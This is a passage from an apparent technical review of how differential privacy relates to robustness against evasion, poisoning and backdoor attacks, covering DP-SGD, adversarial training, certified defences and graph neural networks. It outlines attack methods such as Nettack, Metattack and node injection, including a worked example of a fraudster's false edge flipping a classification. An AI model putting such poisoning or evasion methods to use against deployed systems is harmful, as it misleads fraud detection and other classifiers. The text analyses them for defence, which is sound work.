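Here C is the clipping norm, m sets the number of neurons, d is the number of values in a patch, σₙ is the size of the privacy noise, and σ₀ is the size of the random starting weights. The attacker's limit is ζ, and p specifies how to measure it, with p = ∞ for a limit per pixel. The σₙ term arises for the same reason as the shift in the linear model. Each step adds noise to the weights, the noise accumulates in proportion to √T, and the attacker exploits all the weights at once.

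Xu and Chen conclude that the noise can make a model more vulnerable. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem does not prove their conclusion because it gives only an upper bound on the loss. If the bound rises from 2 to 3 as noise increases, the actual loss may stay at 1. The bound also contains the term TC/m, which grows faster with training than the noise term and shrinks as clipping tightens. This fits Zhang and Bu's advice to use a small clipping norm.

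A second theorem gives a lower bound on the expected loss for clean inputs, and this bound does rise with the noise. It also holds under attack, since an attacker can always leave an input unchanged. But it only confirms that noisy training makes a worse classifier. Showing that the noise helps attackers in particular would require a lower bound on the extra loss that an attack causes.

The experiments don't fill this gap. The tests on real images used DP-SGD with ε = 3, C = 0.1 and a limit of 4/255 per pixel. Xu and Chen made the object in each image smaller by adding a border and shrinking the image back to its original size.

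| Share of padding | MNIST: clean | MNIST: robust | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 95% | 58% | 3% |
| 26% | 97% | 89% | 54% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 51% | 1% |
| 75% | 86% | 1% | 46% | 0% |

The comparison doesn't show whether private training caused the 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because it includes no network trained without privacy. Ordinary networks also do very badly under such attacks. Zhang and Bu cite one whose accuracy on ImageNet falls from 76% to zero at the same limit. On MNIST, their own ordinary network had 97.9% accuracy at this limit, so the 95% here suggests a small loss at most. The effect of padding also has an explanation that doesn't involve privacy. A smaller digit contributes less to the score, while the attacker can still alter every pixel, including the border.

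Xu and Chen did vary the noise in their experiments on synthetic data, and the loss under attack rose with the noise for some classes and groups. This is better evidence for their claim, though the data was built to match the theory.

Their work also suggests caution about public pre-training. They took networks pre-trained on ordinary images and fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network's clean accuracy fell from 91% without rotation to 37% at 67.5 degrees. Pre-training on ImageNet may help with CIFAR-10 partly because both consist of everyday photographs, so an operator with medical scans might gain much less.

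### Other privacy defences

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, July 2026) found a close link between privacy and vulnerability to evasion, but it did not test DP-SGD. It examined seven defences against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a face-recognition model to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. It measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One of the four does not use gradients, so gradient masking is less of a worry than in the earlier studies.

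When an attacker could change each pixel by the usual limit of about 8/255, every model's accuracy fell to roughly zero, including those with no defence, so Torp and colleagues tried much smaller limits. TL-DMI, a defence against reconstruction, takes a network pre-trained on public images and fine-tunes only its later layers on the private ones. On a set of celebrity faces, it cut the success rate of reconstruction from 88% to 19%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 91.1%. But when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level, the defended model's accuracy fell to zero, while the undefended model's was still 89.9%.

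For the three defences designed to reduce what a model retains about its training data, robust accuracy almost completely predicted how often reconstruction succeeded. There was no such relationship for the other four, which interfere with the attacker's search. To test whether the relationship was causal, Torp and colleagues trained networks to rely on fragile features, which are patterns that help classification but that people can't see and tiny changes can destroy. Reconstruction success fell from 84% to 6.5%.

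This is good evidence that fragile features protect against model inversion. It doesn't show that a model with a DP guarantee must rely on them, because DP-SGD limits each record's influence without restricting which features the model learns. The TL-DMI result still indicates that pre-training alone doesn't make a model robust. This is relevant to Zhang and Bu's approach, which also trains only part of a network on top of public features.

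### Training on attacked examples

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer attacks the current model and trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. If γ is the attacker's limit, f(x; θ) the model's prediction with parameters θ and L the loss, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ of L(f(x + Δ; θ), y).

In the min-max objective of adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary learning. Bu, Li and Zhao combined this with DP-SGD in 2021 by replacing every training example with one altered version before clipping the gradients and adding noise. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) tested the combination on small networks without pre-training.

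| Data | ε | Limit per pixel | DP-SGD only: clean | Adversarial training only: clean / robust | Both: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.25 | 94.7% | 99.1% / 94.6% | 94.7% / 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.15 | 81.9% | 85.7% / 76.7% | 72.5% / 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | 54.6% | 66.0% / 33.7% | 43.1% / 24.4% |

Adding differential privacy to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 9 to 30 percentage points. Thakkar and colleagues do not report the robust accuracy of DP-SGD alone, so their results don't directly show how much adversarial training added to it. On MNIST, it probably added a great deal. The private network of Tursynbek and colleagues, which had a weaker privacy guarantee, had only 4.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.2, while the combination of DP-SGD and adversarial training had 73.2% at 0.25. On the two harder datasets, the combination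 also had clean accuracy more than 9 points lower than DP-SGD alone, and on CIFAR-10 it misclassified more than half of the unaltered images.

Adversarial training tends to make models leak more about their training data. On CIFAR-10, Thakkar and colleagues found that membership inference worked better against an adversarially trained network than against an undefended one after about 100 passes through the data. Adding DP-SGD brought the attacker's accuracy back to about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers still doubted whether the formal privacy guarantee holds, because the method adds no noise when it produces the altered examples and uses a new version of each record in every pass.

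That doubt seems unnecessary if the trainer makes each altered example from only a single record and the current model. The current model is already a private output, so using it again adds no privacy loss. As in ordinary DP-SGD, removing a record then removes one clipped gradient from each step that uses the record, so the usual calculation of ε applies. The calculation would fail if the attack on one record used other records in the batch, because one person's data could then influence several gradients.

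If the trainer used four altered copies of each record, clipped their gradients separately and added them, one person could contribute a vector of length 4C, and hiding it would take four times as much noise. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) avoid this with a method from earlier work on private image classifiers. They average the gradients of a record and all its altered copies, then clip the average to length C. Each record still contributes at most C, so the copies use no extra privacy budget.

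The copies take extra computing time. DP-SGD already needs a separate gradient for every record, and attacking each copy adds several more calculations. Wu and colleagues therefore tried a faster version that adds random noise to the copies instead of attacking them. They also penalized the network for giving different answers to a record and its copies. They argue that clipping and noise slow learning, and that a network that stops before it has finished learning tends to have steep gradients around test images, which makes it easier to fool.

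## Can privacy accounting certify that a prediction will not change?

A certificate proves that a particular prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated limit, whereas attack experiments can show only that particular attacks failed. The inequality that defines DP can supply such proofs, and what they cover depends on where the noise is added.

| Where the noise goes | What the attacker may change | Type of attack |
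|---|---|---|
| The test input, or an early layer of the network | The test input | Evasion |
| Training | Some training records | Poisoning |
| Both | Both | Backdoor |

### Noise at prediction time

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applied the definition of DP to evasion. Its method, PixelDP, treats an image as a database whose records are pixels. The network adds fresh noise to the image, or to the output of an early layer, every time it makes a prediction. Two images count as neighbours if they are within a distance L of each other, and DP then guarantees that the network's scores for them have similar distributions.

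Let p_A be the top class's score, averaged over the noise, and p_B the runner-up's. Apart from small δ terms, altering the image can at most divide p_A by e^ε and multiply p_B by e^ε. The answer therefore cannot change if

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Suppose Gaussian noise is added directly to pixels with values from 0 to 1. To protect against alterations of up to L, the noise must have a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · L/ε. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and L = 0.1, that is about 0.48 per pixel, and the top class needs 7.4 times the runner-up's score. With the same noise, a less certain prediction is certified over a smaller distance. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy the condition only up to ε = 0.42, which corresponds to a distance of 0.042.

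The network cannot calculate the average scores exactly, so it estimates them by processing the same image many times with fresh noise. A few hundred repetitions are usually enough. This is a form of randomized smoothing, which predicts by majority vote or average over many noisy copies of the input or the training run. The network must also be trained with noise. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without it, almost no predictions were both correct and certified.

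Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that meet both conditions. For alterations of up to 0.1, it was 60% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the noise reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. An alteration of 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than half a brightness level out of 255, whereas the evasion attacks in the previous section typically changed each value by 4 or 8 levels. PixelDP can in principle also cover limits on how much each pixel changes, but its bounds for them were too loose to be practical.

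PixelDP trains with ordinary gradients, so it gives the training records no privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues describe the method as orthogonal to private training. Its certificates are therefore not evidence that DP-SGD makes a model resist evasion attacks.

An operator who wants both guarantees can train with DP-SGD and add input noise at prediction time, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combined private training with PixelDP's check in this way. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary DP-SGD was not enough for strong certificates, because the network has to classify noisy inputs correctly. Training on noisy copies, as their method does, helps restore certified robustness by preparing the network for those inputs. The certificate still comes from the noise at prediction time, not from the private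 training.

### Noise in training

For poisoning, the random quantity is the trained model. Fix a test input, and let p_A be the probability that training on the clean data produces a model that assigns it to class A, the most likely answer. Let p_B be the same probability for the runner-up. By group privacy under pure DP, k changed records can lower p_A to no less than e^(−kε) · p_A and raise p_B to no more than e^(kε) · p_B. Class A therefore stays ahead if

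p_A > e^(2kε) · p_B, or equivalently k < ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε).

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 10.99, so the condition certifies the prediction against 10 changed records.

If there are only two classes, a sharper argument certifies 16. After 10 changes, the first argument allows p_A to fall to 0.33 while p_B rises to 0.27. Those two numbers add up to 0.60, but the probabilities of two classes must add up to 1, so both cannot happen at once. It is enough to check that the runner-up stays below one half:

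0.1 · e^(0.1k) < 0.5, so k < 16.1.

The definition of DP alone cannot give a stronger guarantee, because a learner can satisfy pure DP at ε = 0.1 and still switch its most likely answer after 17 changes to the training data.

DP treats neighbouring datasets symmetrically, so the operator can estimate the probabilities from the data at hand, even if it is poisoned. If the certificate covers k changes and the attacker made no more than k, training on the clean data would have given the same most likely answer. The certificate does not guarantee that this answer is correct.

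DP-SGD has a positive δ, which weakens the condition to

k < (1/2ε) · ln[(p_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

Even when every training run gives the same answer, so that p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, k has a ceiling because a positive δ keeps the logarithm finite. Without δ, the logarithm would be infinite.

### Why one training run is not enough

A single trained model tells the operator little about how often other runs would give the same answer, so the operator has to train many models on the same data with fresh randomness and count their answers. These counts give only estimates, so the certificate must use a lower limit for p_A and an upper limit for p_B. For 99% confidence in each limit, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a margin of √(ln(100)/(2N)) for N runs.

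Suppose 90% of the models choose class A and the rest choose class B, again with ε = 0.1.

| Training runs | Lower limit on p_A | Records certified, general condition | Records certified, two-class argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 10 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 8 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.42 | none | none |

The certificate applies to the most common answer across many runs. An operator who deploys only one of the models gets a weaker guarantee. In this example, one run in ten gives the other answer even on clean data, and after 16 changes nearly half of the runs might.

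Deploying all the models also weakens privacy. By the simplest accounting, a thousand models with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 100. The certificate remains valid because it depends on the ε of a single run, but the training records lose most of their privacy protection.

### Malicious users in federated learning

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the general condition to whole users in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. They used central DP, in which the server clipped each update, so an attacker gains nothing by multiplying an update by 50. In one experiment, 200 users trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and the researchers repeated the training 1,000 times.

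With ε = 0.63, the network had a clean accuracy of 97%, and the certificates covered up to about four malicious users for the most secure test images. Many other images had weaker certificates or none. The limit comes from δ, which was 0.0029, not far below 1/200. With this value, the formula above gives a ceiling of 4.5 users even if all the models agree. A smaller δ would raise the ceiling but require more noise for the same ε.

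Strengthening the privacy guarantee did not always help. For a given pair of probabilities, a smaller ε certifies the prediction against more attackers, but the extra noise makes the models disagree more often. The best ε was about 0.15 for telling airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10 and about 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. When data differed more between users, the models were less accurate and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

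Xie and colleagues also certified predictions against individual poisoned records. At ε ≈ 0.4 on the same digits, this certificate covered up to about 12 records. At a similar ε, they report that the user-level certificate covered about five malicious users, whose data they count as roughly 1,250 images. The figure of five conflicts slightly with their statement that the maximum was about four users, at ε = 0.63. Protecting whole users therefore covers far more poisoned data if a few users hold all of it. The record-level certificate also assumes that malicious users run DP-SGD as instructed, which the experiments on local DP showed to be risky.

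Accepting less certainty reduced the total privacy loss. On CIFAR-10, certifying predictions against up to four malicious users at 80% confidence used a total ε of 10.15, which would correspond to 70 models at ε = 0.145 each.

### Many records and a faulty proof

In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) reported much larger certificates for ordinary centralized training. They trained 1,000 small networks with DP-SGD on Fashion-MNIST and reached a certified accuracy of 52.21% against 80 changed records, compared with at most 27.23% for other certified defences using the same type of network. For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 networks on subsets of 10,000 images, and their largest certificates covered about twice as many changes as those of the other defences.

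Their gain came partly from a new version of group privacy for DP-SGD, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* shows that its proof contains an error. The proof treats 80 changed records as one record that appears in more batches. With batches of 128 drawn from 60,000 images, at least one of the 80 appears in about 16% of batches, and two or more appear in about 1.3%. When two or more appear, they can shift the sum of clipped gradients by 2C or more, but the proof assumes a shift of at most C.

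A simple repair is to assume that all 80 records appear whenever any of them does, which is safe but far too pessimistic. The figure of 52.21% therefore has no valid proof. The correct figure may not be much lower, because the changed records rarely appear in the same batch, but someone would have to recalculate it.

### Privacy profiles

The same 2026 paper proposes a more exact method that uses the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds at each ε. One training procedure satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and an analysis that uses only one pair discards most of the information in the profile. The method calculates the profile for R added or removed records directly, weighting each possible number of changed records in a batch by its probability. It then finds the worst effect that any attack consistent with the whole profile could have on p_A and p_B.

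An approximation from the paper shows how much this helps. When each batch is a small share of the data and the noise is large, all the steps of DP-SGD together act much like a single addition of Gaussian noise. With sampling probability γ, T steps and noise multiplier σ, a two-class prediction is then safe if

R · γ√T/σ < z(p_A),

where z(p_A) is the point below which a standard normal random number falls with probability p_A. For p_A = 0.9, z is 1.28.

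In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch held about 128 of the 50,000 images and σ was 3. Eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps, so the left side is about 0.048R. At p_A = 0.9, the prediction is safe against 26 added or removed records. The same training run satisfies DP with ε of roughly 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but group privacy with that single (ε, δ) pair certifies only 10 records, even with the sharper two-class argument. If p_A rises to 0.99, the profile certifies 48 records. Training for twice as long at p_A = 0.9 reduces the number from 26 to 18, because the attacker's records influence more steps.

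Even without accounting for the error in estimating p_A, these numbers are small compared with the attacks in earlier experiments. The *Witches' Brew* attack altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, about ten times as many as even the 0.99 prediction can withstand.

The experiments used an 18-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the profile method certified higher accuracy under poisoning than Liu and colleagues' accounting. The certificates weakened as training continued from 8 passes to 15.

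### Covering the trigger as well

The profile method combines DP-SGD with Gaussian noise on the test input to cover both the poisoned records and the trigger of a backdoor attack. For each source of noise, it computes the distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities with and without the attacker's changes. The two sources are independent, so their losses add, and a computer can calculate the distribution of the sum, which gives a profile for the whole procedure from training data to final answer. Earlier methods could combine noise of one type, such as Gaussian with Gaussian, but had no practical way to combine input noise exactly with the random batches of DP-SGD.

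In the Gaussian approximation, the two effects combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. If the trigger moves the input by a distance d and the input noise has standard deviation s, the prediction is safe when

(R · γ√T/σ)² + (d/s)² < z(p_A)².

For the same CIFAR-10 training run, with p_A = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the certificate allows 24 poisoned records instead of 26 if the trigger has size 0.1, and 16 if it has size 0.2. p_A must be 0.9 with both kinds of noise present, which is harder than with training noise alone.

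The paper gives joint certificates of this kind for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with several trigger sizes. It also covers an attacker who slightly changes some training images instead of adding or removing records. In that case, the operator adds noise to the training images too.

Joint certificates suit faint triggers. Even turning one corner pixel from black to white, as in the federated backdoor on EMNIST, moves the image a distance of 1. For a visible patch, a certificate for the training noise alone may be more useful. The operator can apply it to the patched image, and it then guarantees that poisoning did not change the answer that clean training would have given. A small patch in the corner seldom changes a model's answer unless the training data contains a backdoor.

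### Certificates without privacy

An operator who needs protection from poisoning but not privacy can avoid the noise. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) splits the training data into N parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. A record that the attacker adds or removes affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 100 models vote 90 to 10, adding or removing 39 records can at most narrow the vote to 51 to 49, so the winner stays the same.

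This certificate has no sampling error, because training is deterministic and the operator counts every vote. It is also larger than the 26-record certificate in the DP-SGD example with the same 90% agreement. The comparison somewhat favors DPA, because with 100 parts each model trains on only 500 CIFAR-10 images, so the models may agree less often. DPA also gives no privacy, because a single record can determine one model's vote. PATE, the private method that resisted backdoors best with its noise switched off, uses the same kind of splitting.

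The two approaches can work together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* derives the privacy profile of a model drawn at random from the N parts and combines it with input noise. If the input noise alone has the profile δ(ε), the combination has the profile R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ(ε). This gives a backdoor certificate without adding noise to the gradients.

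*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) needs only one training run. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight in the network, and at each step it widens these limits to include every update that the permitted poisoning could produce. When training ends, the limits contain every model the attacker could have caused. If all the models within them give the same answer to a test input, the permitted poisoning cannot change that answer. This guarantee does not rely on randomness or voting.

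The limits can become very wide, because the fast version of the method lets the attacker choose the worst records separately for each weight. In a test with 128 points, a model with ten parameters and one flipped label, the fast version computed limits with a total width of 340 in about two seconds. An exact calculation gave a width of 15 but took 54 minutes. The fast version works best with large batches and few passes through the data, and works poorly on problems with many classes.

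On MNIST with flipped labels, DPA gave stronger certificates than Abstract Gradient Training in every case tested. But DPA trained 3,000 models, each on about 20 labelled images, which took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues took the DPA results from the original DPA paper, so the two methods did not use the same networks.

Their method did better when most of the network stayed fixed. They pre-trained a classifier to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out one type of abnormality. They then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the missing type. The certified accuracy stayed above the pre-trained model's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans in each batch. Changes at prediction time were much harder to guarantee against. Even with no poisoning, certified accuracy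 fell below 50% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.009, a little over two brightness levels.

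## What changes when the training data form a graph?

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them, such as bank accounts and the payments between them. A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. A common task is node classification, in which the operator knows the labels of some nodes, such as which accounts have committed fraud, and wants the model to label the rest. The links can make the model much more accurate, but they also let an attacker change the prediction for a node without altering that node's own features.

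### One false edge among five nodes

Suppose accounts A, B and C have all exchanged payments with one another, while D and E have exchanged payments only with each other. Each account has one numerical feature, and the model classifies an account as honest if its final score is positive. In one message-passing step, the model replaces each account's number with the average of that number and its neighbours' numbers. A starts with 4, B with 3 and C with 2, so A's number becomes (4 + 3 + 2)/3 = 3.

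Now suppose that D, a fraudster, sends C a small payment, which adds an edge between them.

| Node | Feature | True graph: step 1 | True graph: step 2 | With edge C–D: step 1 | With edge C–D: step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

After one step, the false edge changes only the scores of C and D. In the second step, C and D pass the change on to their neighbours, so all five scores differ from those in the true graph. D's score rises from −1 to 0.33, and the model now classifies D as honest, although D's own feature is still −1. D's score changes more than C's, partly because D has fewer true neighbours to dilute the false one.

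Real GNNs use long feature vectors and learn how to combine them. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write layer k as

h_v⁽ᵏ⁾ = COMBINE( h_v⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, AGGREGATE{ h_u⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ : u is a neighbour of v } ),

where h_v⁽ᵏ⁾ is the representation of node v after k layers. AGGREGATE might be a sum or an average, and COMBINE usually contains the weights that training adjusts. With two layers, the prediction for a node depends on everything within two edges of it.

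### Attacks on edges, features and nodes

Nettack, a targeted attack, alters edges and features to make a GNN misclassify one chosen node. The attacker first trains a simplified two-layer GNN as a stand-in for the operator's model. This stand-in computes softmax(Â²XW), where Â is a table of the links, X holds the features and W the learned weights. Multiplying by Â twice passes information along two edges, as in the example above. Because there are no other functions between the two layers, the attacker can quickly calculate how much each possible change would favour a wrong class for the target. Nettack makes the most harmful change that preserves important properties of the graph, so that the changes are hard to notice, and repeats this until it has used up its budget. The operator then trains on the altered graph.

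Metattack, also called Mettack, aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph. The attacker needs to know how an edge would change the training and therefore the finished model. Metattack trains a stand-in model and differentiates through all the training steps, which gives a gradient for every possible edge. This is computationally demanding, because even a graph with 2,708 nodes has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes. A later method samples the pairs instead, and its developers used it on graphs with over 100 million nodes.

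Attackers can also change only the features. According to Dai and colleagues, an early study of poisoning found that this was less effective than changing edges, and generally failed to change the prediction for the target, because each node has so many features. The study also found that attackers tend to add edges between dissimilar nodes rather than delete existing ones. This suggests a simple defence, which is to delete edges between nodes with dissimilar features.

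An attacker can often create new accounts more easily than alter the records of existing ones. The first node-injection attack, NIPA, adds fake nodes, chooses their links and gives them false labels to reduce overall accuracy. A later one, G-NIA, can attack a chosen target with a single injected node. Backdoor attacks on graphs use a node or a small group of linked nodes as the trigger, in place of the patch on an image.

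### Where poisoning and evasion overlap

With images, the training set and the test inputs are separate, so poisoning and evasion are separate attacks. Many graph tasks are transductive, meaning the nodes to be classified are already in the training graph, but without labels. Finding fake accounts among a social network's current users is one example.

In a transductive task, a false edge next to a test node can change the gradients during training, and so the model's weights. It also stays in the graph, where the model uses it to compute the test node's prediction. The five-node example shows only this second effect, since it has no weights to train and the false edge still changes D's label. A defence that protects only the weights therefore doesn't stop the false edge from affecting the prediction directly.

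In an inductive task, the operator trains on one graph and makes predictions on another. Poisoning and evasion are then separate again, as long as the attacker can reach only one of the two graphs.

### What counts as one change

A definition of differential privacy for graphs must specify how neighbouring datasets may differ. *Sok* (Mueller, Usynin and colleagues, 2022), a review of differential privacy on graphs, distinguishes three main choices. Under edge-level DP, neighbouring graphs differ by one edge. Under node-level DP, they differ by one node together with its features, its label and all its edges. Graph-level DP applies to collections of many graphs, such as molecules, and neighbouring collections differ by one whole graph.

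These definitions determine how many changes an attack counts as for group privacy. The counts below assume that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one unit. If they may differ by replacing one, each 2 becomes a 1.

| Attack | Edge-level DP | Node-level DP | Graph-level DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete one edge (Nettack, Metattack) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Change one node's features | not covered | 2 | 2 |
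| Inject one node with its edges (NIPA, G-NIA) | not covered | 1 | 2 |
| Add 50 edges to one existing node | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Add one whole graph to the collection | not applicable | not applicable | 1 |

Edge-level DP is appropriate when an attacker can only create links between existing nodes, and node-level DP when the attacker can create accounts. *Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning* (2023) suggests that edge-level DP may be enough for privacy, because it also resisted attempts to infer whether a node was in the training data. That argument does not extend to poisoning, because edge-level DP does not limit the effect of an injected node's features or its possibly false label.

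Some definitions of differential privacy don't protect the edges themselves. Under fixed-graph DP, neighbouring datasets have the same nodes and edges, and can differ only in the data attached to one person's edges, such as the text of that person's emails. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do by adding an edge.

Graph-level DP is the simplest case. In *Differentially Private Graph Classification with GNNs*, Mueller, Paetzold and colleagues (2022) trained models on collections such as the heart recordings of 1,125 people, with each recording turned into a graph of twelve linked signals. Each person contributes one separate graph, so ordinary DP-SGD works, with one clipped gradient per graph. The poisoning bound for images and tables therefore applies unchanged, although Mueller and colleagues set δ to 1/n, which is much larger than is usually advised. As with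 images, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who alters a graph at prediction time.

### One node in 111 examples

Clipping bounds a record's influence on a step of DP-SGD only if the record affects a single gradient. In a GNN, the training example for a node includes its neighbours, so one node can change many gradients.

Daigavane, Madan and colleagues (2021), in *Node-Level Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks*, first limit how often this can happen. They sample the edges so that each node passes information directly to at most K others. With r layers, a node can then appear in its own example, in K examples one edge away, in K² examples two edges away, and so on, for a total of at most

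N(K, r) = 1 + K + K² + … + Kʳ = (Kʳ⁺¹ − 1)/(K − 1).

With K = 10 and two layers, the attacker's node can affect 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 examples. Clipping limits each example's gradient to length C, but the attacker's node could reverse the gradient's direction, a change of up to 2C. The sum of the gradients can therefore change by up to 222C, whereas adding or removing one image changes it by at most C. An operator who used the ordinary DP-SGD calculation would add far too little noise for the stated ε. A third layer raises the number of examples to 1,111. *Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling* (2023) gives the same bound on the change, even when only one node's features differ.

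Treating the 111 examples as a group would give a valid but very weak guarantee, since group privacy multiplies the limit by e^ε for every example. Daigavane and colleagues instead calculate how many of the affected examples are likely to fall into the same batch. In one of their graphs, with 90,941 training nodes and batches of 10,000, the average is about 12 of the 111. With this method, the privacy loss grows only in proportion to N(K, r).

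The noise still has to be large. On ogbn-arxiv, a network of papers linked by citations, their one-layer private GNN reached 62.9% accuracy with ε of at most 12, compared with 67.8% for an ordinary GNN. A neural network that ignored the citations and trained without privacy reached 55.2%, so the private GNN still benefited substantially from the links. But at ε = 12, the guarantee allows one injected node to multiply the probability of any outcome by about 163,000, which is too much to limit poisoning usefully. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2023) are more critical of the method in *Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, saying that it needs an ε of at least 15 for acceptable accuracy.

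Xiang and colleagues also found that nodes with more outgoing edges had more effect on the model during training. An attacker who injects a node would therefore want to give it many outgoing edges. Capping the number of edges a node can use should limit this attack even without noise, much as clipping limited the effect of long gradients.

### Noise in the weights or in the neighbourhood

Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *GAP*, put the noise somewhere else. Their method adds it where the model combines information from neighbours, in these steps:

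1. Train an encoder, a small network that shortens each node's feature vector, without using the edges.
2. Scale every node's vector to length 1.
3. For each node, add up its neighbours' vectors, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Scale the noisy sums to length 1 and repeat step 3 for each further hop, so that information travels one more edge.
5. Store the results and train a classifier on them, without using the edges again.

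Adding one directed edge puts one more vector of length 1 into one node's sum. With σ = 2, this shifts the sum by at most half a standard deviation of the noise. The edges affect the model only through these noisy sums, so the number of training steps doesn't matter for edge-level privacy. For K hops, the guarantee is

ε = K/(2σ²) + √(2K ln(1/δ))/σ.

For node-level privacy, the operator must also limit how many neighbours each node has and train both the encoder and the classifier with a method such as DP-SGD.

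The important difference for an attacker comes at prediction time. The private GNN of Daigavane and colleagues has noise only in its weights, and they write that it needs no restrictions after training. It can use a test node's whole neighbourhood unchanged, including any false edges. In the five-node example, D's attack would still work even if the operator had trained the weights with a tiny ε. GAP predicts from the stored noisy sums in a transductive task and computes new noisy sums for a new graph. Its guarantee therefore covers every step from the edges to the predicted labels, and group privacy limits both ways a false edge can do harm.

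The noise that hides false edges also hides true ones. D has one true neighbour, whose vector also has length 1, so noise that hides a false edge hides D's true edge just as well. A node with 100 similar neighbours is less affected by the noise, since their vectors add up to a length of nearly 100, and one false edge barely changes that sum. Sajadmanesh and colleagues note that GAP is less accurate on graphs with few edges per node, and that a change in the neighbourhood has more influence on such nodes. An attacker who can choose a target would probably choose a node with few edges.

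An attacker can also exploit the limit on neighbours. Suppose an operator enforces it by sampling ten neighbours for each node, and an attacker injects an account linked to a thousand users who already have ten neighbours each. The new account could displace a true neighbour in many of the samples, so one injected node would affect far more than ten others. Bobocea and Smith warn in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026) that simple ways of limiting the number of edges can produce very different results on two graphs that differ only in one node and its edges. A guarantee that depends on a limit therefore protects against an attacker only if the attacker cannot disrupt its enforcement.

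Bobocea and Smith solve this problem for models whose training examples are edges, such as comments that one user writes to another. Their algorithm limits how much one node can change each sum of gradients, however many edges the node has. On two text-classification tasks, it was about as accurate as a method with the weaker fixed-graph guarantee. Training a model with 27,000 parameters took about five hours, compared with nine minutes for the other method. Their algorithm doesn't yet apply to GNNs, in which a node's features are also part of its neighbours' examples.

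### The poisoning bound on Cora

Cora, a citation network that many GNN papers use as a test, has 2,708 papers and 5,278 edges in its usual undirected form. (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, list 5,429 edges, which makes almost no difference here.) Suppose that an attacker changes 5% of the edges, or 264. Under pure edge-level DP, group privacy allows the error to grow by a factor of at most e^(264ε). To keep the increase to a factor of two, the operator needs

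ε ≤ ln 2 / 264 ≈ 0.0026 per edge.

If a model misclassifies 20% of papers, even this tiny ε would allow its error to rise to 40%. The guarantee must also cover the model's predictions, as GAP's does. Otherwise, the false edges could still directly affect the predictions for test nodes.

By GAP's formula, this would take noise with a σ of about 2,600 for two hops and δ = 10⁻⁵. The δ term would add another 0.4 percentage points to the bound on the error. A paper in Cora has about four neighbours on average, so the sum of their vectors typically has a length of at most four, and the noise would hide the citations completely.

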